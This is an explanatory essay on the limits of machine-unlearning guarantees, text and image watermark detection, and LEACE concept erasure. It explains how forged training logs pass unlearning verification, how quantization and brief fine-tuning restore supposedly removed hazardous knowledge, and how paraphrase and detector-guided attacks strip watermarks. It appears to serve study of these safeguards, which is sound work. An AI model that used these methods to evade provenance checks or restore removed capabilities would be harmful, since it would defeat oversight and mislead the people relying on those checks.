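*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) showed that a valid training log doesn't prove that a model has unlearned a record. Each training step averages the updates from a small batch of records, and two different batches can have almost the same average. A provider could therefore replace every batch that contained Alice's record with one that didn't, and present a log that leads to the original model. If unlearning is defined only by the model's parameters, "one could unlearn without modifying the model at all".

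Thudi and colleagues compare training a model to building a castle with Lego blocks borrowed from friends. When one friend wants a block back, the builder could hand over an identical, unused block lent by another friend and leave the castle alone. But a builder who could paint blocks to match could do the same to every friend and claim never to have used anyone's blocks, so the swap is less fair than it might seem.

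"On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning" concludes that unlearning is well defined only for algorithms. A provider can demonstrate only that it followed a particular procedure, and to do so it must open that procedure to outside scrutiny. Certified removal is consistent with this conclusion, because its definition compares the probabilities of all the models a procedure could produce. But no one can check those probabilities by examining only the one model the provider released.

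An honest provider is very unlikely to produce a misleading log by accident. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions about the data, the chance of randomly drawing a suitable substitute is extremely small unless someone has engineered the data for that purpose. This result does little to help Alice, who wants the check in case the provider is dishonest.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile*, showed that a dishonest provider can pass both the backdoor test and the replay check while keeping information from the deleted data. The provider retrains on the permitted data, so its log is genuine, but it uses the deleted data to guide the retraining. They proved that such a log passes even if the verifier allows no error, and tested the approach on three sets of small images.

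Those experiments don't show a large benefit from cheating this way. After a tenth of the CIFAR-10 images were deleted, the dishonest model scored at most 83.8 out of 100 on the deleted images, compared with 83.6 for an honestly retrained model. The dishonest model also took slightly longer to train. Zhang and colleagues do report a larger benefit when deletions fall unevenly across the classes. Another version, which reworks the original log and needs less computation, scored 100 on the deleted images, but the backdoor test detected it. It passes the replay check only when the verifier tolerates small discrepancies.

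Cryptography may make cheating harder. In *zkUnlearner* (2025), the provider produces a zero-knowledge proof, which shows, without revealing the data, that it carried out a stated computation. The system includes defences against two published ways of forging a log. This is the kind of formal guarantee about a procedure that Thudi and colleagues wanted, but someone may still find another way to forge a log.

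### Auditing the algorithms

Sarmasarkar and colleagues built an auditor that puts a lower bound on an unlearning method's true ε, much as earlier audits did for differentially private training. They divide a pool of candidate data into batches. In each run, they add a randomly chosen half of the batches to the training set, train a model on it, and then use the unlearning method to remove the added batches.

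The auditor sees only the final model's responses and guesses which batches had been in the training set, abstaining where it is unsure. If the unlearning were perfect, about half of its guesses would be right. A higher success rate gives a lower bound on ε. The auditor knows the model's starting parameters and the order of the data, and it practises on many models before the test. A customer with access to a single model couldn't carry out this audit.

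The tests used CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, and the text of Shakespeare's plays. The candidate data were 4,500 randomly chosen photographs from CIFAR-100 and the lines of 33 roles from the plays. The table gives the main lower bounds, which hold with 95% confidence and assume δ = 0.

| Method | Proof valid for these networks? | ε on CIFAR-100 is at least | ε on Shakespeare is at least |
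|---|---|---|---|
| Model clipping (limits the parameters and adds noise) | Yes | about 0 | not tested |
| Hessian method (one step based on curvature, then noise) | No | 142.5 | 4.18 |
| More training on the remaining data | No | 81.5 | 16.06 |
| Training to do worse on the deleted data | No | 79.5 | 0.17 |

Rewind-to-delete, another method with a valid proof, also had low bounds. The Hessian method works on the same principle as the one-step method for linear models. According to Sarmasarkar and colleagues, its proof assumes a convex loss, which these networks don't have. Because of this assumption gap, a company that quoted the theorem's ε for this network would be badly wrong, even though the theorem is true.

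The ε of 142.5 is for about 2,250 photographs deleted together. It allows probabilities to change by a factor with 62 digits, but by the group privacy calculation, an ε of about 0.06 per photograph would be enough to allow the same change for the whole set. The audit therefore rules out any small ε for the set, but it doesn't show that a single person's photograph is exposed.

The contrast between methods with and without valid proofs is also less clear than it looks in the table. The auditor had 4,500 single-photograph batches to make guesses about for the methods without proofs, but only six batches of 750 for model clipping. There are 20 ways to choose three batches out of six, so even perfect guesses in all 100 runs could only have shown that ε was at least about 3.2. Sarmasarkar and colleagues used large batches because certified methods leave too little trace of small ones to detect.

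The auditor's lower bound on ε for model clipping was near zero, even when the claimed ε was 100,000, which is no guarantee at all in practice. Either the method removes far more of the data's influence than its proof guarantees, or the auditor is too weak to detect what remains. Sarmasarkar and colleagues raised this question and ran two simpler tests with convex losses, where they expected tighter results. At a claimed ε of 5, their best lower bounds were 0.29 and 1.45.

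A low bound also doesn't show that a method has a proven guarantee. Training the Shakespeare model to do worse on the deleted lines gave a bound of only 0.17, though nobody has proved anything about that method. The method might work well in this case, or it might leave traces that the auditor doesn't test for.

### Removing dangerous knowledge

Safety researchers also use "unlearning" for attempts to make a model lose a kind of knowledge, such as knowledge that could help someone build a biological weapon. Certified removal doesn't cover this, because it requires a definite list of records to remove. Bogen and colleagues cite the 2024 interim report on AI safety for the AI Seoul Summit, which stated that unlearning "can help to remove certain undesirable capabilities". The report sensibly qualified the claim with "can help", but most of the evidence doesn't support a word as strong as "remove".

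The usual test is WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25%, but a score above that doesn't always show knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions, so it used harder versions for its own tests.

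A low score can also be temporary. Developers often compress models by storing each parameter with fewer bits. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024), language models kept an average of 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to forget, but this rose to 83% after compression to four bits. The unlearning may have changed the parameters so little that rounding undid it. Newer methods can avoid this. *KUDA* (2026) reports that hazardous knowledge didn't return after compression to eight or four bits, although the four-bit models performed somewhat worse overall.

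Unlearning is harder to preserve under further training. In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026), a standard unlearning method reduced a model's accuracy on the biology questions to 26%, but brief further training raised it to 51%. With the paper's own method, accuracy stayed at 26% under the same conditions. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) reports that adding its technique to existing methods reduced how much knowledge came back, even among models that had initially forgotten equally well.

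These results come from audits, so they depend on which attacks the researchers tried. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) tested several well-known unlearning methods under a wider range of training settings and found that none prevented the knowledge from returning.

Relearning doesn't by itself show that the knowledge was still in the model, since any capable model can learn a subject from texts about it. The useful comparison is with a model that never saw the material. O'Brien and colleagues made such models by filtering documents on the topic out of the data before training. Their strictest filter removed 8% to 9% of documents, and filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training. The filtered models, with 6.9 billion parameters, resisted further training on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as safeguards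 added after training could withstand.

O'Brien and colleagues also trained the models further on unrelated text. The models with safeguards added after training soon recovered their performance on biology questions, but the filtered models didn't. The models can't have learned the answers from unrelated text, so the first group must have had the knowledge all along. This is the best evidence that those safeguards had suppressed the knowledge without removing it.

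Other comparisons also favour filtering, but by varying amounts. In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), a model regained unlearned knowledge after 13 million tokens of further training, compared with 92 million for a strictly filtered model. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), undoing a filter that removed individual words and word fragments took 13 times as many tokens as undoing unlearning in a 1.8-billion-parameter model, while undoing a filter that removed whole documents took only 1.5 times as many. Filtering's advantage grew with model size.

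Filtering training data doesn't guarantee that a model can't use the knowledge removed. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models answered questions well when given the relevant passage, as a search tool might provide. One kind of safeguard added after training prevented this, so they recommend combining it with filtering. None of their defences withstood further training combined with supplied passages. They state these limits in the abstract and body of the paper, along with the amount of training the models resisted.

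### What unlearning can do for law and policy

Bogen and colleagues, who include computer scientists and legal scholars, argue that no general statement about unlearning can settle whether a company has met its obligations, because that depends on what a particular law requires.

If someone objects that a company used their data without consent, removing the data may be enough, even if the model can still infer things about that person from other people's data. In other cases, hiding the information may be enough. In 2019 the EU's highest court ruled that Google had to hide certain search results from users in member states, but the ruling didn't necessarily require Google to delete the underlying data. A filter on a model's outputs similarly hides information, though the filter may have to store the information it is supposed to block.

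Copyright is harder, because it covers works that are "substantially similar" to the original, and courts have no formula for judging similarity. Bogen and colleagues cite CommonCanvas, an image generator whose training data contained no unlicensed copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse. It can still draw a recognisable Mickey, because the data included people's own photographs of the character. Even a company that had retrained its model without any Disney pictures couldn't promise a court that the model would never produce one.

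It is unclear what to remove from a model to rid it of dangerous knowledge. Someone could work out the formulas of toxic molecules from high-school chemistry, but removing all of it would be far too broad. The danger also depends on what the user already knows, which no change to the model can control. Bogen and colleagues therefore tell policymakers not to expect models that can do "everything but X". They suggest that regulators ask whether a company made reasonable efforts to remove data and suppress related outputs, instead of demanding perfect results.

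They also thought that technical solutions were unlikely to improve much soon. This seems slightly too pessimistic, since some methods resist compression and some slow relearning. But their main argument doesn't depend on how good the methods are, because even a perfect way to remove records wouldn't determine which records to remove or what the model could infer from the rest.

### The case for approximate unlearning

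The strongest argument for approximate methods is that thousands of people might ask a company to delete their data, and retraining a large model for each of them would be impractically expensive. If the only alternative is to leave the model unchanged, a method that makes it much less likely to repeat someone's address is worth using even without a proof.

The argument is strongest for models that a company runs on its own servers. Outsiders can prompt such a model but can't change its parameters, so attacks that require compression or retraining are much less of a threat. When O'Brien and colleagues tested models only with prompts, safeguards added after training did about as well as filtering the training data, and slightly better on multiple-choice questions. The company can also monitor how people use the model and add filters. Once the company publishes the parameters, anyone can retrain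 the model, and the company can't recall the copies.

Unlearning methods that take little compute often damage knowledge that nobody wanted to remove. *RA²* (2026) checks for this with harmless questions on topics close to the dangerous ones. It uses O'Brien and colleagues' filtered model as a reference, because a model that had lost only the dangerous knowledge should answer these questions about as well as one that never learned it.

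A company can also use an approximate method temporarily. Bogen and colleagues mention that it could collect deletion requests and leave those records out of its next training run. Until then, the company could truthfully tell Alice that it had deleted her record from the training set and made the model less likely to repeat it, but not that the model had unlearned it.

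## What a watermark detector establishes

Watermarks are hidden signals in the text and images that a model produces. For some watermarks, researchers have proved a limit on the false positive rate, the share of unmarked items that a detector wrongly flags. But teachers and editors usually have other questions, such as who wrote an essay or whether a photograph is real.

### The green-list test

A language model writes each token by scoring every token in its vocabulary, turning the scores into probabilities and picking one token at random according to those probabilities. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) introduces a way to leave a pattern in these picks.

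Before the model picks each token, the watermarking program uses the last few tokens and a secret key to seed a random number generator, which selects a fixed share of the vocabulary, γ, as the green list. It then adds a constant, δ, to the score of every green token. This multiplies a green token's odds against any token not on the list by e^δ, or about 7.4 when δ is 2. If the model was equally likely to write "grey" (green) and "overcast" (not green), it now picks "grey" over "overcast" 88% of the time. The list keeps changing, so "overcast" may be green in the next sentence.

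The detector needs the key but not the model. It reconstructs the green list at each position and counts how many of the text's T tokens were on their lists. Call this count G. If someone wrote the text without the key, each token had a probability γ of being green, so G should be about γT. The test measures how far G is above that number, in standard deviations:

z = (G − γT)/√(Tγ(1 − γ)).

Suppose γ is 0.25 and 90 of 200 tokens are green. About 50 would be green by chance, with a standard deviation of √37.5 ≈ 6.12, so z = 40/6.12 ≈ 6.5. If scores follow a bell curve, one that high occurs by chance in about one text in 30 billion. Kirchenbauer and colleagues use z = 4 as an example threshold, which in theory gives a false positive rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵, or about one text in 30,000.

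This guarantee is strong because it requires no assumptions about how people write. *Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) defines the false positive rate as a probability over the random choice of key, and requires the limit to hold for every possible text. Detectors that use no watermark look for typical AI phrasing instead, so their error rates depend on the writer. Zhang and colleagues cite a finding that several of these detectors were biased against people who aren't native speakers of English. The stated accuracy of one such detector has led to legal action.

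A company may use the same key for billions of texts. If a human-written text happens to match that key, the detector will flag it every time, so retesting can't clear the writer.

### SynthID-Text

Google DeepMind published another method, SynthID-Text, in 2024 and uses it in its Gemini models. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) says that Claude uses a version of it.

*On Google's SynthID-Text LLM Watermarking System* (Omidi, Dong and Wang, 2026) describes the method as a knockout tournament between possible next tokens. Suppose a model has written "The weather today was cold and" and the tournament has two rounds. The program draws four candidates from the model's usual probabilities, with repeats allowed, and gets "overcast", "grey", "windy" and "grey". The key and the preceding tokens give each word a 0 or a 1 in each round. In the first round, "overcast" has a 1 and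 beats "grey", which has a 0. "Windy" also has a 0, so it ties with the other "grey", and the program picks "grey" at random. In the second round, "grey" has a 1 and "overcast" has a 0, so the model writes "grey".

The simplest detector averages these 0s and 1s over every token and round. Unmarked text should average 0.5. In marked text, the expected average for a round is

(3 − C)/4,

where C is the probability that two competing candidates are the same token. If two words are equally likely, C is 0.5 in the first round and the average rises to 0.625. If only one word makes sense, C is 1 and the average is 0.5, exactly as in unmarked text. The watermark therefore can't show up in text where the model has no real choice.

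In a test on 400-token answers from one of Google's Gemma models, SynthID-Text detected 85% of the watermarked texts at a false positive rate of 1%. Omidi and colleagues report 73% for the best earlier method.

### How many flags are wrong

A detector with a false positive rate of 1% flags 1% of unmarked texts. The chance that a flagged text is unmarked also depends on how common marked texts are, though it is easily mistaken for the same 1%.

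Suppose a university checks 10,000 essays, of which 2% carry the watermark, and the detector finds 90% of those. It correctly flags 180 of the 200 marked essays. It also flags 1% of the 9,800 unmarked ones, which is 98 essays. Of the 278 flagged essays, 98 are unmarked, so about 35% of the flags are wrong. In general, if p is the share of texts that are marked, d the share of those that the detector finds and f the false positive rate, the share of wrong flags is

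f(1 − p) / (f(1 − p) + dp).

If half of the essays were marked, only about 1% of the flags would be wrong. A stricter threshold also helps, provided the detector still finds most of the marked essays. At a false positive rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵, the university would expect fewer than one wrong flag in 10,000 essays.

Detectors that report a probability that a text is marked can also have this problem. For example, Omidi and colleagues explain that SynthID-Text's Bayesian score includes an estimate of p from a labelled collection of texts. If half of that collection was marked, a score of 95% means odds of 19 to 1. At the university, where 2% of the essays are marked, the same evidence gives odds of 19 to 49, or a probability of 28%.

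The false positive rate also depends on whether it is counted per text, per student or per key. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of essays without a watermark and its errors are independent, a student who hands in 30 such essays has about a 26% chance of at least one false flag. A similar problem arises when a company gives each customer a separate key so that it can trace a text to an account. *Multi-use LLM Watermarking and the False Detection Problem* (2025) shows that the upper limit on the false positive rate rises with the number of keys tested. With 1,000 independent keys, a rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵ per key becomes about 3% per text. The paper proposes using some of the tokens for a single watermark shared by all customers, which the detector checks first. The limit for that check doesn't depend on the number of customers.

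### When the measured rate exceeds the theoretical one

The strict threshold helps only if its predicted false positive rate is accurate, and in early tests it often wasn't. In *Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models*, Fernandez, Chaffin and colleagues (2023) tested 100,000 unmarked Wikipedia passages in several languages, using ten keys on each. This gave a million results for each version of the watermark, whereas earlier studies had used about 500 unmarked texts. False positives were much more common than the theory predicted, especially at strict thresholds.

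One cause was that the bell curve is only an approximation. In the worked example, it gives a probability of about one in 30 billion for 90 or more green tokens out of 200. The exact probability is about one in 1.5 billion, or 20 times as high. The approximation is worse for short texts. *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) found that a false positive rate of 0.1% required a threshold close to 4 for short texts, instead of the theoretical 3.09.

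Repetition was the other cause. The formula assumes that tokens are coloured independently, but the same token after the same context always gets the same colour. Suppose 100 of a text's 200 tokens are repeats of one such combination. One key in four would make all 100 green, raising G to about 125 and z to about 12, which would flag the text. Under the formula, such a score is practically impossible. Lists and tables often contain repetition like this. Fernandez and colleagues show an unmarked article about a genus of insects, full of repeated line breaks, for which the test gave a probability of 10⁻²¹.

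The arithmetic behind the theoretical rate was correct, but its assumptions did not hold. Kirchenbauer and colleagues had already warned about repetition and suggested counting each repeated sequence only once. When Fernandez and colleagues did this and used exact probabilities, the measured rates matched the theory, except in a version with a single fixed green list, where false positives remained slightly more common than predicted.

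Without this correction, some groups of writers face more false flags than others. *ByteMark* (2026), which marks text byte by byte, used a threshold with a theoretical false positive rate of 2.28%. Counting every repeat raised the measured rate to 5.1% for Chinese text and 4.0% for German. Once the detector skipped repeats, the rates were between 1.9% and 2.4%. *TANGO* (2026), which tested a watermark for a different kind of language model, instead found that ordinary text scored lower than the theory predicted, so the detector would flag it less often than expected.

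Few studies are large enough to check a strict false-positive threshold. In *TANGO*, the detector flagged none of 500 unmarked texts, but the true false-positive rate could still be as high as 0.74% at 95% confidence. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (2026), a benchmark for images, audio and video, calculates that showing the rate is below one in 1,000 takes 3,688 independent items with no false positives. The benchmark itself had 85 unmarked images and six unmarked video clips. By the same calculation, if none of six clips is falsely flagged, the true rate could still be as high as 46%. Confirming a rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵ by testing alone would take about 120,000 unmarked texts with no false positives, so a proof is especially valuable here.

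### What a positive result leaves open

Even a correct detection doesn't show who wrote a text. If someone writes a report in Polish and asks Claude to translate it into English, Claude chooses every word, so the translation carries the watermark even though the research and argument are the person's own.

Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that communications teams that use Claude to clean up, translate or format press releases "could stamp those documents with an AI signature". That is right about translation, but light proofreading is less of a risk because the watermark affects only the words that Claude chooses. If Claude changed ten tokens in a 200-token text under the green-list method and all ten were green, the z-score would be only about 1.2.

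A detection doesn't authenticate the text's content either. Adding a 20-token sentence to the worked example would lower z from 6.5 to about 6.2, and the detector would still flag the whole passage. A detection therefore doesn't show that the model wrote every statement in the passage, since someone could have inserted a false one. This limit exists because developers want watermarks that survive editing, and such a watermark can't also show that nobody has edited the text.

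Attributing a text to one company's model also assumes that the company has kept its key secret, since anyone with the key could deliberately choose green words. Stellman (2026) notes in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* that AI companies tightly control their keys and detectors, and that most people can't test for Claude's watermark. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists who can apply to use the company's detector, including regulators, journalists, researchers and educational organisations. A school could therefore have access to a detector that the student it accuses can't use.

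### What a negative result leaves open

A negative result suggests only that a text lacks one particular watermark. In the university example, only 20 of the 9,722 unflagged essays, or 0.2%, carry the watermark. But if 3,000 of the unmarked essays came from AI models that don't use this watermark, about 31% of the unflagged essays would be AI-written.

The detector can also miss text from a marked model. Heavy editing, paraphrasing or a translation by someone else may remove the pattern. Short passages contain too few token choices for the pattern to show clearly. If 45% of the tokens are green, as in the worked example, a text needs about 75 tokens to reach z = 4, and a 50-token text reaches only 3.3.

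The watermark is hard to detect in predictable text of any length. Anthropic gives the example of a sentence about Isaac Newton's *Principia*, where the only correct next word is "Mathematica". Computer code generally carries less of the watermark for the same reason, though its comments can carry more. For several older Claude models, Anthropic warns that the watermark may be unreliable if a developer changes the settings that control how randomly the model picks words.

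### Whether a watermark can resist removal

Zhang and colleagues call a watermark strong if no attacker with limited computing power can remove it without making the output significantly worse. They proved that, under two assumptions, strong watermarks are impossible. A weak watermark only has to survive a specified set of changes, such as edits to a limited number of words.

First, the attacker can judge how well any answer responds to the original prompt. Second, the attacker can make small random changes that have a reasonable chance of preserving quality, and a long enough series of them can lead from any good answer to any other. The series must also "mix" quickly, meaning the text soon stops depending on the answer it started from.

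In the proof, the attacker starts with a marked text and makes one change after another, rejecting any that lower the quality. After enough changes, the text no longer depends on the original, so it no longer depends on the key. The false positive limit, which protects innocent writers, restricts how often the detector flags any text that doesn't depend on the key, including the attacker's. If the limit is one in 30,000, the detector will miss the attacker's text almost every time.

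The final text doesn't have to mean the same as the original. A student, for example, only needs a different essay that earns the same grade. Prompts with only one good answer break the second assumption, but Zhang and colleagues point out that nobody can watermark those answers anyway. They tested a version of the attack on three text watermarks. On the green-list method, the average z-score fell from 6.2 to 1.6, and GPT-4, an OpenAI model they used as a judge, only slightly preferred the originals.

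In *Sandcastles in the Storm*, Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025) tested whether the two assumptions hold in practice. To check for mixing, they took two answers to the same prompt, altered one up to 1,000 times and asked AI models which answer the result came from. The models were right in all 4,555 tests, so the texts had not mixed. To check the other assumption, they compared automated judges of quality with human ratings. The best judge scored 77.4 out of 100.

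They then ran attacks on three watermarks and removed the mark from 26.1% of texts on average. People who reviewed samples of these texts found that the quality had often suffered, which reduced the average success rate to 10.5%.

These results weaken the claim that attackers can easily remove any watermark today. The mixing test is less decisive than it seems, because a text can lose its watermark long before it loses all resemblance to the original. The attacks removed some watermarks even though the models could still trace every altered text. The averages also cover 21 combinations of watermark and attack, including some in which the attack never worked, whereas a real attacker would choose the best attack. Against one watermark, the most successful attack worked on 49% of texts even after the human review.

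Harel-Canada and colleagues acknowledge that they had few reviewers and that better automated judges could make such attacks practical. Their judges were models from 2024, and current ones are probably better. They also found that attackers who could see the detector's score and stop when it was lowest would have succeeded 36% of the time before human review, compared with 26% without the score. This gives companies a good reason to restrict access to their detectors.

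### A numerical limit

Francati, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models*, proved a different limit, which doesn't assume that attackers can judge quality. Three of them had also worked on the earlier theorem. They studied watermarks that hide a secret codeword in the output, written in an alphabet of q symbols. If an attacker can change more than a share

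1 − 1/q

of the symbols, each independently of the others, no detector can reliably recognise the altered codeword and also avoid flagging unrelated text. With two symbols, the limit is one half.

To see why, suppose someone replaces every symbol with one chosen at random. Each new symbol matches the old one with probability 1/q, so on average a fraction 1 − 1/q of the symbols changes. The result contains no information about the original codeword, and a detector that flagged it would have to flag random strings too. Francati and colleagues also constructed codes that work at any rate of change below the limit, so nobody can prove a lower limit for all codes of this kind.

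When a watermark is guaranteed to survive changes to some of its symbols, those symbols are part of a hidden code and need not correspond to words or pixels. The guarantee therefore does not mean that the watermark survives until someone has changed half of a picture. Francati and colleagues tested an image watermark whose code consists of plus and minus signs inside the image generator. Cropping and resizing a picture changed about half of those signs and erased the watermark, although the picture looked the same. The researchers note that removing a watermark from text usually takes much more extensive changes.

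### Overreading the impossibility theorem

People can overread negative theorems as well as guarantees. Harel-Canada and colleagues describe Zhang and colleagues as "asserting that any such scheme can be defeated without degrading output quality", and write that the result could leave "no viable path to enforce ethical standards or trace misuse". This summary makes the theorem sound much broader than it is, though they go on to explain its assumptions accurately.

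The theorem doesn't cover weak watermarks, which Zhang and colleagues say can keep AI text out of training data, make cheating and misinformation harder, and help trace exact copies. A weak watermark can catch the many students who submit AI-written essays without first making hundreds of careful changes. The paper's title refers to "strong" watermarking, but Zhang and colleagues say early on that they will omit the word "strong" from then on, which makes the theorem slightly easier to misread.

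Harel-Canada and colleagues conclude that watermarking is "far more robust than theoretical models suggest," but their experiments are audits, which can't rule out better attacks.

### How companies and journalists describe watermarks

Anthropic says that its watermark can't distinguish "Claude wrote this" from "Claude heavily edited this", and that a missing mark doesn't mean a text was produced without AI. Its help page calls a detected mark "not fully conclusive".

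Neither of Anthropic's explanations gives a false positive rate, a detection rate or a minimum text length. Without these numbers, a school that receives a positive result can't estimate how likely that result is to be wrong. The probability that Claude partly wrote a text also depends on how common Claude's writing is among the texts people check, so Anthropic's key alone can't determine it, although Anthropic writes that it can.

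Journalists have sometimes overstated what a watermark detector can establish. Android Authority said that SynthID, Google's family of watermarks, lets people learn whether an image "is the real deal". Detecting the watermark can show that an image came from one of Google's generators, but its absence doesn't show that the image is real. The article also quoted at length Anthropic's warnings about its own text watermark, so a careful reader could have worked out this limitation.

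*The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a POLITICO article headlined "Hiding your use of AI is about to get much harder thanks to Brussels". The headline is fair for people who paste long, unedited answers from a model that watermarks its output into a document that someone later checks, but much less accurate for people who use a model without watermarking or rewrite what they paste.

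### The EU's marking rules

The POLITICO headline refers to Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of generative AI to mark their output in a machine-readable form. The duty has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026 and to those already on the market since 2 December.

In June 2026, the European Commission published the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* to help companies comply with the Act. According to the code, it is voluntary and adds no obligations beyond the Act. It covers marking methods that are "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as technically feasible". The last five words narrow the scope, which matters because of the limits on removal and on short or predictable text. The Commission said that, after publication, it and the AI Board, which represents the member states, would assess whether the code is adequate.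 Anthropic says the code has around 190 signatories.

The law firm Slaughter and May explains that the code combines hidden marks with digitally signed metadata, a note attached to a file that records where the file came from. The metadata can be more informative than a watermark, but a screenshot removes it. Uuk reports that the drafters set a threshold for text of 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words, after discussions with major providers. Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting, said that watermarking harms the quality of only very short texts.

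Hidden marks are also separate from the labels that people see. The Act requires anyone who publishes a deepfake, or some kinds of AI-generated text on matters of public interest, to label it. The code treats text differently if a person has reviewed it and taken editorial responsibility for it, so an article can carry a hidden watermark without a visible label. The Commission says in *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) that the rules "help people recognise when content has been generated or altered by AI". That is a reasonable claim about marked and labelled content, and the Commission doesn't say that all other content is made by humans.

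Each company has its own key, so checking a text against every major model may require many detectors. If ten independent detectors each had a false positive rate of 1%, about 10% of unmarked texts would receive at least one false flag. Companies could avoid this by using much stricter thresholds, but they would then miss more of the text their own models wrote.

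## Erasing a concept from a model's representations

Concept erasure aims to remove a particular kind of information from a model's internal representations, such as the gender of the person a text describes. The best-known method, LEACE, has a complete proof, but the proof covers only one way of extracting that information.

A language model turns text into lists of numbers, called internal representations, and each layer computes new lists from the previous layer's. In BERT, an early Google language model, each list has 768 numbers. To find out what information these representations contain, researchers train a probe, a separate classifier that predicts some attribute from a representation. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) starts with BERT's representations of short biographies. From these, a probe could correctly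 predict whether the subject was a man or a woman 99.4% of the time.

An employer that sorts CVs using a model's representations may want to erase gender from them so that the software can't use it. Interpretability researchers, who study how models work, erase a concept to see how much worse the model performs, which indicates how much it relied on that concept. In both cases, erasure changes the numbers the model computes but not its parameters, whereas most machine unlearning changes the parameters.

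### Equal averages

LEACE ("least-squares concept erasure") protects against linear predictors, whose score is a weighted sum of the numbers in a representation, plus a constant. In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) define linear guardedness to mean that no linear predictor of an attribute has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess. This must hold for every loss that is convex in the predictor's score, meaning that its graph never curves downwards. Cross-entropy and squared error, the usual losses for training classifiers, are both convex in this sense.

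The central theorem is that linear guardedness holds exactly when every class has the same average representation:

E[X | Z = i] = E[X] for every class i,

where X is the representation and Z is the attribute.

If every class has the same average representation, no linear predictor can achieve a lower convex loss than a constant guess. A linear predictor's average score over a class equals its score on that class's average representation, so its average score is the same for every class. With a convex loss, the average loss over a spread of scores is at least the loss at their average, so replacing the predictor with that constant can't make the loss worse. Equal averages are also necessary. If two classes had different averages, starting from the best constant guess and tilting the scores slightly in the direction of the difference would lower the cross-entropy loss.

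Many edits would make the averages equal. Replacing every representation with zeros would do it, but the model would then be useless. Belrose and colleagues found the edit that moves the representations least, measured by the average squared distance. With two classes, their formula usually simplifies to

r(x) = x − d · [dᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [dᵀΣ⁻¹d],

where d is the difference between the class averages, μ is the overall average and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the numbers vary together. The fraction measures how much x resembles one class more than the other, and the edit moves x along d by that amount.

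Sometimes this edit removes all information about the class. In an example from the paper, one class sits at (1, 2) and (−1, 0), and the other at (1, 0) and (−1, −2). The edit moves the first class down by one unit and the second up by one, so both end up at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and no method can tell them apart. Setting the second coordinate to zero would also have hidden the class, but the average squared distance moved would have been twice as large.

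LEACE also makes only small changes to the representations of real models. It removed 17 dimensions to erase information about parts of speech (noun, verb and so on) from BERT. An older method, INLP, removed 360 and still left some of the information readable.

The guarantee is exact only for the data that engineers use to calculate the averages. On new text, the class averages will usually differ slightly.

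### A guarantee that erases nothing

Suppose instead that class A consists of the points (1, 1) and (−1, −1), class B consists of (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and all four points are equally common. Both classes average (0, 0), so linear guardedness already holds and LEACE changes nothing. But multiplying the two coordinates gives 1 for every point in class A and −1 for every point in class B, so the product always identifies the class. Taking linear guardedness to mean that the information is gone is therefore a property gap.

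A linear rule also does better than chance here. It scores each point (x, y) as x + y − 1 and assigns the point to class A if the score is positive. The table shows the results, with squared error measured from a target of 1 for class A and −1 for class B.

| Point | True class | Score | Answer | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | A | 1 | A | 0 |
| (−1, −1) | A | −3 | B | 16 |
| (1, −1) | B | −1 | B | 0 |
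| (−1, 1) | B | −1 | B | 0 |

The rule classifies three of the four points correctly, while a constant answer gets only two right. The theorem still holds because it concerns loss, not accuracy. The rule's average squared error is 4, while a constant score of 0 would average only 1. Counting mistakes isn't a convex loss, since a score of −3 for a point in class A counts as one mistake, just as a score of −0.1 would. The definition of linear guardedness therefore doesn't cover accuracy.

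The accuracy can be much higher than 75%. If class A has 99 points at 1 and one at −99, and class B has 99 points at −1 and one at 99, both classes average zero, but a point's sign gives the right class 99% of the time.

Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell had already warned in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (2022) that a limit on loss doesn't directly limit accuracy, and they proposed a separate guarantee for accuracy. If two groups are equally common and no linear classifier can predict the group with accuracy more than ε above chance, a linear yes-or-no classifier's rates of "yes" for the two groups can differ by at most 2ε.

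LEACE's theorem gives no such limit on decisions. Belrose and colleagues prove that linear guardedness is equivalent to "statistical parity" for every linear classifier. Their appendix defines statistical parity as equal average scores, but in discussions of fairness the phrase often means that a system selects the same share of each group. In the table, both classes have an average score of −1. If class A were women and class B men, an employer who interviewed everyone with a positive score would still interview half the women and none of the men.

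In a less contrived case, BERT's representations of the biographies, LEACE reduced logistic regression's accuracy at predicting gender to chance. The accuracy of a classifier that predicted the person's profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

For each profession, Belrose and colleagues also compared the share of women that the profession classifier correctly identified with the share of men. The typical gap fell from 0.198 to 0.084 after erasure. But when they refitted the classifier to the edited representations, the gap rose to 0.158, reversing about two-thirds of the improvement. The edit makes the average representations of women and men equal across the whole dataset, but not separately among nurses or surgeons.

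### Recovering gender from other answers

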